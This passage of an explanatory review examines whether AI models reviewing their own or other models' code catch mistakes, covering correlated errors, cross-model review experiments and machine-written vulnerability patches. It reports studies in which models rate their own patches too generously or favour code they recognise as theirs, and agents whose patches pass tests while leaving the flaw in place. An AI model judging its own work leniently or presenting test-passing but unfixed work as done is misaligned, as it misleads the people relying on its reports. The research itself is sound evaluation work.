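Nobody has established why models make the same mistakes, and there are probably several reasons. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, so they can all learn the same common misconception or insecure way of writing a lookup. Some models also learn from other models' output. The similarity between models from different developers is consistent with both explanations, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues isolated the effect of training data.

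Models' design and later training may also contribute. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic architecture agreed more on their errors. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to an unusual architecture may not be enough to make errors differ. They saw only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

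The task itself must explain some shared failures. Knight and Leveson's students had only ordinary courses and textbooks in common, yet they forgot the same case about points on a line. Even two models with entirely separate training would presumably share some failures of this kind. But different models also sometimes invent the same nonexistent package name, which is easier to attribute to similar training than to a hard problem.

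The request may also cause shared errors. If the studio asks for a button that "looks up a booking by its number" without saying whose booking it is, the writer and the reviewer may both accept the omission without question. Changing the reviewing model may not help much, but a clearer request would, as would a standing rule that customers may see only their own data.

### From multiple-choice questions to code review

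Multiple-choice results can't be used in the formula for two checkers. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong and check whether the wrong answers match. The important quantity for code review is how often both models are wrong.

Two models can often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, even if their failures are uncorrelated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose each model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If only four of those questions are the same, as independence predicts, the models could still choose the same wrong answer on all four. Their agreement on errors would be 100 percent, but the correlation between their failures would be zero. If they instead got the same 20 questions wrong but chose different wrong answers every time, their agreement would be zero and the correlation would be 1. Two reviewers in the second case would miss exactly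 the same defects, even though they misread the code in different ways.

Reviewing code also differs from answering exam questions. An exam question specifies the topic and includes a correct option. A reviewer doesn't know in advance that the fault is in the booking lookup, or that there is a fault at all. Two models might give the same answer when asked whether the lookup checks ownership, but differ in whether they check this unprompted. Their misses in review could therefore be more or less correlated than their exam errors.

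A reviewer can also run the code, search the rest of the repository and write a test. If checking a solution is easier than producing one, a model may catch mistakes that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues raise this possibility and expect that similarity between models could still matter, but they didn't measure it. The coding experiments by Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues are more relevant because they count actual program failures, but their models wrote code and did not review it.

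Researchers could measure shared misses directly by giving several reviewers the same code with known defects and recording which defects each reviewer misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes close to this. It reports that reviewers' findings overlap by 52 percent within one model and by 37 to 46 percent across models. But two reviewers whose findings overlap little may still miss many of the same defects, because there may be defects that neither finds.

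## Experiments in which models review their own and each other's code

Song's experiment is one of a handful that test AI reviewers directly. They bear on a disagreement about what makes a reviewer independent. Some people think a model can review its own code well enough in a fresh session, with no memory of writing the code, while others think the reviewer must be a different model. Companies that sell AI review make both arguments.

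### The case for a fresh session and the case for a different model

Daksh Gupta co-founded Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer. Gupta noticed that the busiest author of pull requests among Greptile's customers was Devin, which ran on the same models as Greptile. *AI Code Review* (Gupta, 2025) defends this arrangement. It argues that each call to a model starts from nothing, so a model reviewing its own code has no memory of writing it. It adds that the two products take the model through different steps, and that human colleagues also share much of their training and knowledge.

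Gupta is open about the commercial interest. The argument's weakness is that a fresh session removes only the memory of the conversation. If training has made a model prone to omit ownership checks, the model will be just as likely to omit them in the next session.

Itamar Friedman, a co-founder of the AI review company Qodo, takes the opposite view in *AI monocultures* (Friedman, 2026). CodeRabbit, which reviews code from other companies' agents, also benefits if people distrust self-review. It sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47 percent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written.

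Anthropic's Claude Code team begins its review process with a Claude review in a fresh session. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and reported a serious bug in 29 of them. However, paddo gives no figure for how many bugs a second Claude review of the same changes would have reported.

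### Claude and Codex on contest problems

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote a Python program for every problem, then reviewed its own programs and the other model's.

The reviewer received the problem and the draft but had no memory of earlier attempts, so even self-review took place in a fresh session. It could not run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged, and that program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

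| Writer | Reviewer | Passed, of 116 | Pass rate | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 83 | 71.6% | | |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | | |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

A fix here is a problem on which the draft failed and the reviewed version passed, and a regression is the reverse. The pass rate alone doesn't show how many of each occurred. Claude's review of its own work repaired three programs and broke three others, which left the pass rate unchanged.

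Codex's drafts improved by a statistically significant amount whether Claude or Codex reviewed them. Claude's review led to a net gain of 21 solved problems and Codex's own review to a net gain of 15, so self-review provided about 70 percent of the benefit of Claude's review. The paper's main comparisons don't test whether Claude's review was better than Codex's own. By the test that Xiang and colleagues use elsewhere, the six-problem difference would reach the usual threshold for significance only if Claude's review succeeded on every problem where Codex's self-review did.

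Codex did worse than Claude at reviewing Claude's drafts. Each reviewer repaired three of the ten faulty programs, but ten programs are too few to say much about whether a model has blind spots when it reviews its own code. The difference came from the 106 working programs, of which Codex broke 13 and Claude broke 3.

Claude working alone also beat every cross-model pairing. Having Codex write and Claude review cost about 44 cents per problem, nearly twice the 23 cents for Claude alone, and solved two fewer problems. A team that can use Claude as a reviewer can usually use it as the writer too. Claude's review may have improved Codex's drafts so much because Claude was in effect solving the problems itself, since it had the full problem statement and could replace the draft. If so, the gain reflects Claude's skill at contest problems more than its ability to find faults in someone else's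 code.

### What the reviewers changed

Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes. In one regression, Codex replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window with an incorrect one that used a different data structure. In another, Codex deleted an edge-case check from its own draft. One of Claude's fixes to a Codex draft only removed formatting marks around the program, which had stopped the testing software from reading it. Xiang and colleagues don't count how many of the 26 fixes were this trivial.

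Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex tends to rewrite code from scratch when it reviews, while Claude tends to make one small repair. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They didn't count the rewrites, and their own table of cases lists their example of a small repair by Claude as a review by Codex.

The experiment's set-up may have caused many of the regressions. The reviewer always had to submit a program and was told to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which encourages unnecessary changes. On GitHub, an AI reviewer usually leaves comments, and somebody can ignore a bad one. Tests could also catch many regressions before a merge. If a perfect set of tests had chosen between each draft and its revision, Claude's drafts would have reached 109 passes with either reviewer, and Codex's drafts would have reached 109 with Claude's review and 104 with Codex's. This would have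 removed nearly all of the harm from choosing the "wrong" reviewer.

Xiang and colleagues mainly recommend having Claude review Codex's code rather than the reverse. They note that the difference between the two arrangements, 104 passes against 96, is not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that Claude was better at writing code to begin with, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from that of the skill gap. The experiment covers one pair of models on short, self-contained programs, and newer versions of both models have since come out.

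### Which errors two reviewers find between them

Song tested whether a second model finds different errors. The experiment used 30 artifacts, all in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, according to Song's logs, and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude reviewed the artifacts under four arrangements, and three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each reviewed them under two. With three runs of each arrangement, there were 900 review sessions.

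Song measures the overlap between two reviewers by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 different errors, 35 of which both found, so the overlap was 35/85, or 41 percent.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in separate fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
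| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once, on the same 145 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The 14-percentage-point gap between the first two rows is statistically significant and is the best support in these experiments for using a second model. But GPT-5.4 was also a better reviewer than the second Claude session. It found 64 errors by itself, while Claude's other two runs found 37 and 29. Adding a stronger reviewer would raise the total even if both models tended to miss the same kinds of errors.

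The lower half of the table, which covers 145 errors because one GPT-5.4 session failed, is a partial check on this. When GPT-5.4 reviewed everything twice, it found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the 4-point difference could be chance. The gain in the headline comparison could therefore come from using a different model, a more capable one, or both.

Song's design can't separate the effect of using a different model as reviewer from the effect of that model's skill, because Claude wrote every artifact and each of the other models represents a different level of skill. Separating them would take at least one more set of artifacts, written by GPT-5.4, with Claude and GPT-5.4 each reviewing both sets. On the new set, a Claude review should add more than a second GPT-5.4 review if difference matters, but GPT-5.4 should still be the better addition if only skill matters.

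The weaker models' results suggest that a reviewer's skill matters a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like GPT-5.4, comes from a different company than Claude, but it found only 20 percent of the errors in an average session with the full request, compared with 27 percent for Claude in a fresh session. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total only from 85 errors to 87. This suggests that products like Copilot, which combine three reviewer models, may gain little from the third, at least if it is no stronger than the others.

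The two models' misses were also moderately correlated. Claude missed 94 of the errors it had planted, and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65, or 43 percent of the total. The formula for two checkers gives a correlation of about 0.31.

On the ten code artifacts, the advantage of using a different model disappears. Song scores reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7 percent on code and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2 percent. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors but also raised more objections that matched no planted error. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 percent and Claude 24.5 percent. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten artifacts of each kind is a small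 sample. Even so, the headline result is weaker evidence about code than it seems.

Using a different model as the reviewer can also introduce mistakes. By a rough keyword count, 9 percent of the other models' wrong findings came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

### Problems with Song's records

Song audited the records before the final analysis and excluded two sets of them. The first was a run of 30 self-reviews. The script that created the files already contained 92 percent of the findings word for word, so Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. Song also left out 14 sessions with other models that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, because an earlier analysis had scored them as reviews that found nothing.

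The other 330 same-model records also lack raw model output, and Song describes them as unverified. The main comparison relies on some of them. In the first run, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, but the software that matched findings to planted errors looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some planted errors that Claude found. GPT-5.4 ran in an agent that could read files in its working directory, and nobody recorded which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the answer key, but Song can't rule out that GPT-5.4 had access to it.

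Planted errors also limit what can be learned about shared blind spots. Claude inserted these errors on purpose, so it could recognise them as errors. The mistakes that matter most in self-review are those a model makes without realising anything is wrong, and planting can't produce them. Xiang and colleagues' experiment is much simpler, but it is a better test of self-review because it used the models' natural mistakes.

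### Five reviewers that miss the same bugs

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five models from four companies the same 150 code samples, 100 with small planted bugs and 50 from real bug fixes. All five models found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. Four of the five caught none of the performance bugs, such as code that queries a database once for every item in a list, so adding another reviewer from this group would have helped little with those bugs.

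One of the three researchers works for VibeOps, which makes AI review software, and the models all used its instructions. The best model's F1 score fell from 0.85 on the planted bugs to 0.07 on the real ones. The size of the drop may be exaggerated, because the researchers located the real bugs automatically from the lines that each fix changed, and a fix often changes lines that have nothing wrong with them. A drop is still believable, since the real changes were about twenty times as long and the bugs were less familiar.

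Claude Haiku 4.5 also found more bugs than the larger, more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it raised more false alarms. Reviewing skill evidently doesn't follow directly from size or price, so a team that picks its reviewer by either could choose badly.

### The effect of a fresh session

Gupta's argument assumes that a model judges its own code better without the conversation in which it wrote that code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models write patches for real bug reports from open-source projects and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the user's message included the patch. The projects' tests showed which patches worked.

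The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | Score |
|---|---|
| In the response that contained it | 0.89 |
| In the next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |

Most of the loss came from failing patches, which GPT-5 rated too generously when it had just written them. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and telling a model that it was the author made little difference by itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 0.99 even when the conversation made the patches look like its own.

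On this task, a fresh session did as well as a different model. But both scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a different model to do better. Reviewers in the other experiments scored far below 0.99, so these patches were probably unusually easy to judge. The prompts were also short and simple, and Khullar and colleagues didn't test the long sessions in which coding agents normally work.

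Song found a much smaller effect. Claude's F1 score was 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the conversation that had produced the artifact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewer in the fresh session also lacked the original request, which confounds the comparison. Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no faulty reasoning for it to defend. The result therefore doesn't show that a fresh session is useless.

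When Song asked Claude to look for anything it had missed, in the same conversation where it had already reviewed the artifact, it scored 21.7 percent, significantly below the score from a fresh session. An agent that keeps rereading its own work in one long session may mostly add false alarms.

### Whether models favour their own code

A reviewer might also prefer code that resembles what it would write, even in a fresh session. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves in multiple-choice experiments by Goel and colleagues, but results for code conflict.

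In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (2026), Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, the University of Parma and Imperial College London found that the models they studied did not favor their own code. They had four models write C programs for simple tasks and kept the 89 tasks for which all four programs compiled. Tests showed that 201 of the resulting 356 programs were correct. Each model then judged all 356 without knowing who had written them.

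Two of the four models were useless as judges. Gemma 7B approved almost all the code it reviewed, so its high approval rate for its own code is not a sign of favouritism. Llama 3 8B rejected almost everything.

The other two, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral, were right only 56 to 67 percent of the time, depending on whose code they judged. The published accuracy figures imply that, of the 31 faulty programs Llama 3 70B wrote, it wrongly approved about 24 and Mixtral wrongly approved about 27. Because Mixtral approved more of them, Llama 3 70B's approvals don't show that it favored its own code. The faults seem to have been hard for both models to detect. All four models are now very old, so the study is mainly useful as a warning about how to interpret approval rates.

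*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own answers. Twelve models judged answers, including programs for LiveCodeBench problems, against a list of criteria. The researchers also asked the nine judges with publicly available weights whether they had written each answer. Self-preference was stronger when a judge identified the answer as its own. On the programming problems, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

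These results may be compatible. Favouritism can be distinguished from noise only if the judge can tell good code from bad, which the models in the older study mostly couldn't do. The newer result is more relevant to current reviewers. It also weakens the case for relying on a fresh session, since a model can sometimes recognise its own code even when the session that produced it is not in its context.

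### Reviewers that reject correct code

A reviewer can miss faults, but it can also object to correct code, as Codex did when it rewrote Claude's working programs.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often this happens. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three standard collections, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether each program met its description. The models couldn't run the code. In one version of the test they answered only yes or no. In another they also had to explain any objection and supply a corrected program. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, were:

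| Task collection | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, yes or no only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| MBPP | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| QuixBugs | 40.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Asking the reviewer for reasons made it stricter, so it accepted less faulty code but also rejected more correct code. The effect was much larger for GPT-4o, whose rejections of correct HumanEval programs rose from 26 to 73 percent. A model that has to list faults will tend to find some even when the code is correct.

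Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of a failing input. Another 14 percent faulted the code for breaking an unstated requirement. The paper acknowledges that some of the rejections may have been fair, because short task descriptions can have more than one reasonable reading. Even so, a developer who received these reviews would spend a lot of time on faults that didn't exist.

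### Strict and lenient reviewers

Most of the models Jin and Chen tested are out of date, but current models have the same problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on natural mistakes. The researchers collected programs that models had gotten wrong by relying on a false assumption. They paired each with a correct program that the same model had written for the same request on another attempt. Each reviewer judged 2,180 programs written by all ten models.

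Seven of the ten reviewers, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Each reviewer accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in only 4 to 19 percent of the pairs. No reviewer scored above 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

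In paddo's logs, the second model reported a serious bug in 29 of the 51 changes (57 percent) that Claude had passed. A reviewer as strict as the OpenAI models in this experiment could object to about that many changes even if all of them were correct. The second model may well have found real bugs, but we can't tell from the count unless somebody confirms each one.

The same caution applies to any comparison that counts only the faults a second reviewer finds, because a strict reviewer will always look better than a lenient one by that measure.

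Current models did surprisingly badly here, given that Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of Codex's 33 faulty contest programs. The difference is probably due to the information the reviewers had. A contest problem states everything a correct program must do, but a false assumption may look sensible to a reviewer who hasn't seen the evidence against it. The paper's conclusion is limited to reviewers with the information provided in its experiment. The studio's faulty booking lookup is closer to this case than to a contest problem, because the request never mentioned ownership.

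### Running the code as a tiebreaker

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) treats wrongful rejections and shared misses as separate failures with a common cause. Without a fixed reference to check the code against, a reviewer has only its own judgement, which can err in either direction, and a second model adds another judgement of the same kind.

Jin and Chen added a step that tested the code when a reviewer rejected a program and proposed a correction. Their system ran both versions on tests and generally overruled the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent on HumanEval and from 69.0 to 28.9 percent on MBPP. Acceptance of faulty code usually rose slightly, because some faulty programs passed the tests.

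These figures overstate the results most teams would get, because the system used the task collections' own tests, which are better than most teams will have for a new feature. A model could write the tests instead, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites research in which model-written tests mostly checked for the kinds of errors that models make rather than the more varied errors that human programmers make.

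Test results also help models repair code that they judge poorly. In the study by Dolcetti and colleagues, Llama 3 70B was poor at judging whether a program was correct, but it fixed 59 percent of the faulty programs when given a description of a failed test. If a team has time for one more step after the first review, running the code is probably more useful than another review.

### What the experiments support

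Self-review in a fresh session is useful, since Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty programs this way. The strong version of the monoculture argument, that a model can't see its own mistakes, is therefore wrong for these models and tasks. Starting a new session takes little effort, and the results from Khullar and colleagues are a good reason to do it by default.

Using a different model to review code probably helps a little, but the evidence is weaker than advocates suggest. Song's mixed pair found more than a pair of Claude reviews did, and the work on correlated errors gives a reason to expect this. But neither Song nor Xiang and colleagues compared two equally good reviewers, and Codex's review of Claude's drafts shows that the wrong second model can make the results worse. A team choosing a reviewer should first measure how many real faults it catches in the team's own code and how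 often it objects to sound code. If two candidates do about equally well, the one that didn't write the code seems the better choice.

An experiment could settle much of this by having several models of similar skill write ordinary features in a real codebase, then having each model review its own natural mistakes and every other model's. If shared blind spots are serious, each model should miss more of its own mistakes than equally strict reviewers do. *Built on Broken Assumptions* already has most of this design, since its ten writers are also its ten reviewers. But those reviewers differ so much in strictness that the comparison would have to account for how often each one rejects correct code.

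## Vulnerability patches written and tested by machines

Running code is most useful as a check when there is already an input that makes the program fail, and vulnerability reports often include one. If a malformed file crashes a program, a machine can apply a patch, reopen the file and check whether the program still crashes. Vulnerability repair is therefore a good test of how much checking machines can do without people.

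The largest competition of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 original teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in open-source software with no human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of these flaws for the competition so that models couldn't have learned the fixes in training.

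### From a crash to a checked patch

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of all seven systems and the competition's records. Many of them belonged to the winning team, although the organisers and members of other teams also contributed. The systems all worked in roughly the same way:

1. A fuzzer ran the program on huge numbers of altered inputs, while another tool watched for misuse of memory. In most systems, models helped by writing inputs in complicated formats that random changes rarely produce.
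2. Once the system had an input that triggered a flaw, a model read the crash report, searched the code and wrote a patch.
3. The system compiled the patched program and tried the crashing input again. All but one system also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model got the error message and tried again.
4. Most systems then tried more crashing inputs. Three had a model judge some or all of the patches, and two of those three also ran a fuzzer briefly on the patched program.

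The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from every team, so a patch that blocked only one route to a flaw could still fail. They also checked patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

A correct patch earned three to six points, depending on how quickly it arrived, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. A team lost only 6 percent of its total for a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent were. Teams could also gain or lose up to seven points by linking a patch to the flaw it was meant to fix. Seven of the eight incorrect links failed because the patch was bad.

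A 6 percent penalty probably understates how much a maintainer would mind receiving one bad patch for every good one. Accuracy still affected the ranking. Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties and missed second place by 8.7 points.

### Results and costs

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68 percent of the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found. The average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws and 12 patches.

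Patch quality varied much more between teams than these totals suggest. The table lists teams by final score and leaves out duplicate patches.

| Team | Patches submitted | Correct | Spending on computing and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
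| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

Only 99 of the 202 patches were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted most of the wrong ones, in bursts on one or two challenges. The ranking is a poor guide to patching skill because several systems broke down partway through. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed two of the systems.

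DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for models, and a cost of about $152 per successful task. But a "task" could be as small as a verdict on one bug report. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, four times the number of distinct submissions that Zhang and colleagues counted, so that count probably includes duplicates.

The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that the teams patched, though much of that paid for seven teams to do the same work. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaws. This is within the range of bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

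DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for using their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found another 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### A patch that stops the crash but leaves the fault

Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes every available test. As *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, a plausible patch may still leave the flaw in place, remove something users need or add a new vulnerability.

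*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes values to a function, mruby hands over up to 14 of them one at a time but packs 15 or more into a list. The compiler packs the list, while the virtual machine counts the values and expects a list if there are at least 15.

For one kind of statement, the compiler adds two values to the programmer's, so it needs to start packing them into a list when the programmer supplies 13. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it didn't start until 14. With exactly 13 values from the programmer, the total was 15 and the virtual machine expected a list, but the compiler hadn't made one. The virtual machine treated the first value as a list, read the wrong part of memory and crashed.

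The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. A coding agent instead added code at the point of the crash that checked whether the first value was a list.

| Input | With the agent's patch | With the developers' patch |
|---|---|---|
| The reported crashing input | No crash | No crash |
| The same statement, where the first value happens to be a list | Wrong result, with no warning | Correct result |
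| A similar statement that another part of the virtual machine handles | Still reads the wrong memory | Correct result |

The test that came with the flaw covered only the first row. The agent's patch would probably also look fine to a reviewer who read only the changed lines, because checking a value before using it is normally good practice.

### How often plausible patches are wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, running a model from early 2025. Of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, experts judged 20 to be wrong.

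Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test in early 2026 with ten combinations of agent and model, and the team reviewed the patches by hand. The best combination correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 a year earlier. But 20 to 40 percent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, depending on the combination.

The most common fault, found in 55 of these 145 wrong patches, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak.

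The wrong patches also clustered on the same flaws. If they had been spread at random, about 58 of the 63 flaws would have had at least one wrong patch, but only 34 did. This is partly because the ten combinations used only five models. The clustering also fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 newer agents on 213 flaws whose causes lay away from the point of the crash. They made the checks stricter in two steps:

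- The three best agents each stopped the original crash in more than 97 percent of cases.
- When the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, the pass rates fell to between 75 and 82 percent.
- When the patched program also had to pass the project's tests and behave like a correctly repaired version on harmless inputs, about half the patches passed.

All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. The researchers chose flaws that shortcuts would not fix, so agents would probably do better on a typical flaw. But results on well-known flaws can overstate agents' ability. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which the models may have memorised.

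The password company 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws that needed changes in several places. Its paper, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), covers 6,080 patches. Of these, 26.0 percent fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1 percent fixed it but wrongly changed something else, and 53.9 percent left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. These figures include patches that would have failed ordinary tests, so they aren't comparable with the 20 to 40 percent above. Critics told 1Password that its settings may have limited the agents' performance.

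Patches were also clean more often when the bug report was accurate: 31 percent were clean when the report gave verified information about the flaw, compared with 15 percent when it was wrong about the cause or the remedy. This is a problem for a pipeline in which one model diagnoses the flaw and another repairs it, because the second may base its patch on a wrong diagnosis.

These studies give reason to be wary of headline success rates. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports plausible patches for 61 to 72 percent of past flaws, but the share of correct patches could be much lower. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 10.3 percent of patches kept the program working but left it insecure. Such patches are particularly dangerous because users have no reason to suspect a problem.

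### Running the code compared with reading it

DARPA's final included a small comparison of the two kinds of check. The organisers sent the systems 13 warnings from code-scanning tools, of which 8 described real flaws and 5 were false alarms. Two systems relied mainly on a model to read the code and decide, and they judged 10 and 9 of the warnings correctly. That isn't much better than the 8 they would have got right by accepting every warning.

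Trail of Bits' system accepted a warning as real only if it had an input that triggered the flaw. It gave one verdict, which was correct. Team Atlanta's system followed a similar rule and accepted eight warnings, but two were false alarms that it had matched to unrelated crashes. Requiring a real crash gave the systems better evidence, but on fewer warnings.

The results from Shen and colleagues are strong evidence that running more code catches many more mistakes in patches. But their strictest check compared each patched program with a correctly repaired one, which nobody has for a new flaw. A team can instead compare the patched program with the old one, since a patch normally shouldn't change what happens on harmless inputs. This would catch many patches that break working features, but not the silent error in mruby, because the old program gave the same wrong result.

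Reading a patch can reveal mistakes that no available test covers. In an experiment by Team Atlanta, GPT-5.3 Codex chose among patches that several agents had written for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks. Its choices were right at least as often as the best single agent's patches in nearly every comparison, and choosing from three candidates usually worked as well as choosing from ten. These results modestly support model diversity. Comparing a good patch with a bad one may be easier than judging either alone, but the model had to choose a patch even when all the candidates were wrong.

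The most accurate systems in DARPA's final combined several checks. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes and had a model judge the patch, and all 11 of its patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict filtering and easier flaws explain part of that result. No one has tested the systems with individual checks removed, so it isn't clear which checks helped most.

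Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers for now. The human review matters as much as the running, because in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Team Atlanta, experts identified the wrong patches by reading code that had already passed the tests.

### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, describe three kinds of checker.

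| Checker | What it does |
|---|---|
| Programs | Compile the code, run tests, try many new inputs, compare the behaviour of the old and new versions, and analyse the code mathematically |
| A model acting as critic | Compares the old and new code and looks for changes that might break something; the agent then corrects its patch |
| People | Review every patch before Google sends it to an open-source project |

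CodeMender contains both the writer of the patches and the critic that reviews them. Popa and Flynn don't name the critic's model, but CodeMender used Google's Gemini models, so the writer and critic may well miss the same errors. The programs check the patches more independently, at least on the inputs they try.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. In one of Google's examples, the crash report pointed to a memory error, but the cause was elsewhere, in code that handled XML files. CodeMender found the cause, unlike the agent in the mruby example. But Google chose the example, and Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the human reviewers rejected.

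CodeMender can also rewrite code to prevent a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found yet. In the image library libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on memory access. According to Popa and Flynn, those checks would have blocked a flaw that attackers had used against iPhones.

In July 2026, Google began offering CodeMender to business customers. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, reports that CodeMender now tries to exploit a suspected flaw in an isolated environment to confirm that the flaw is real. A model then judges whether the fix follows the customer's rules and leaves important functions intact. The customer's developers review and apply the patch, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

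Google also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for finding flaws in open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that Google tests each patch and withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code. Google engineers also review the patches as a temporary measure during the trial. If Google ends that review, a project's maintainer could be the first person to read a patch.

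### What maintainers receive

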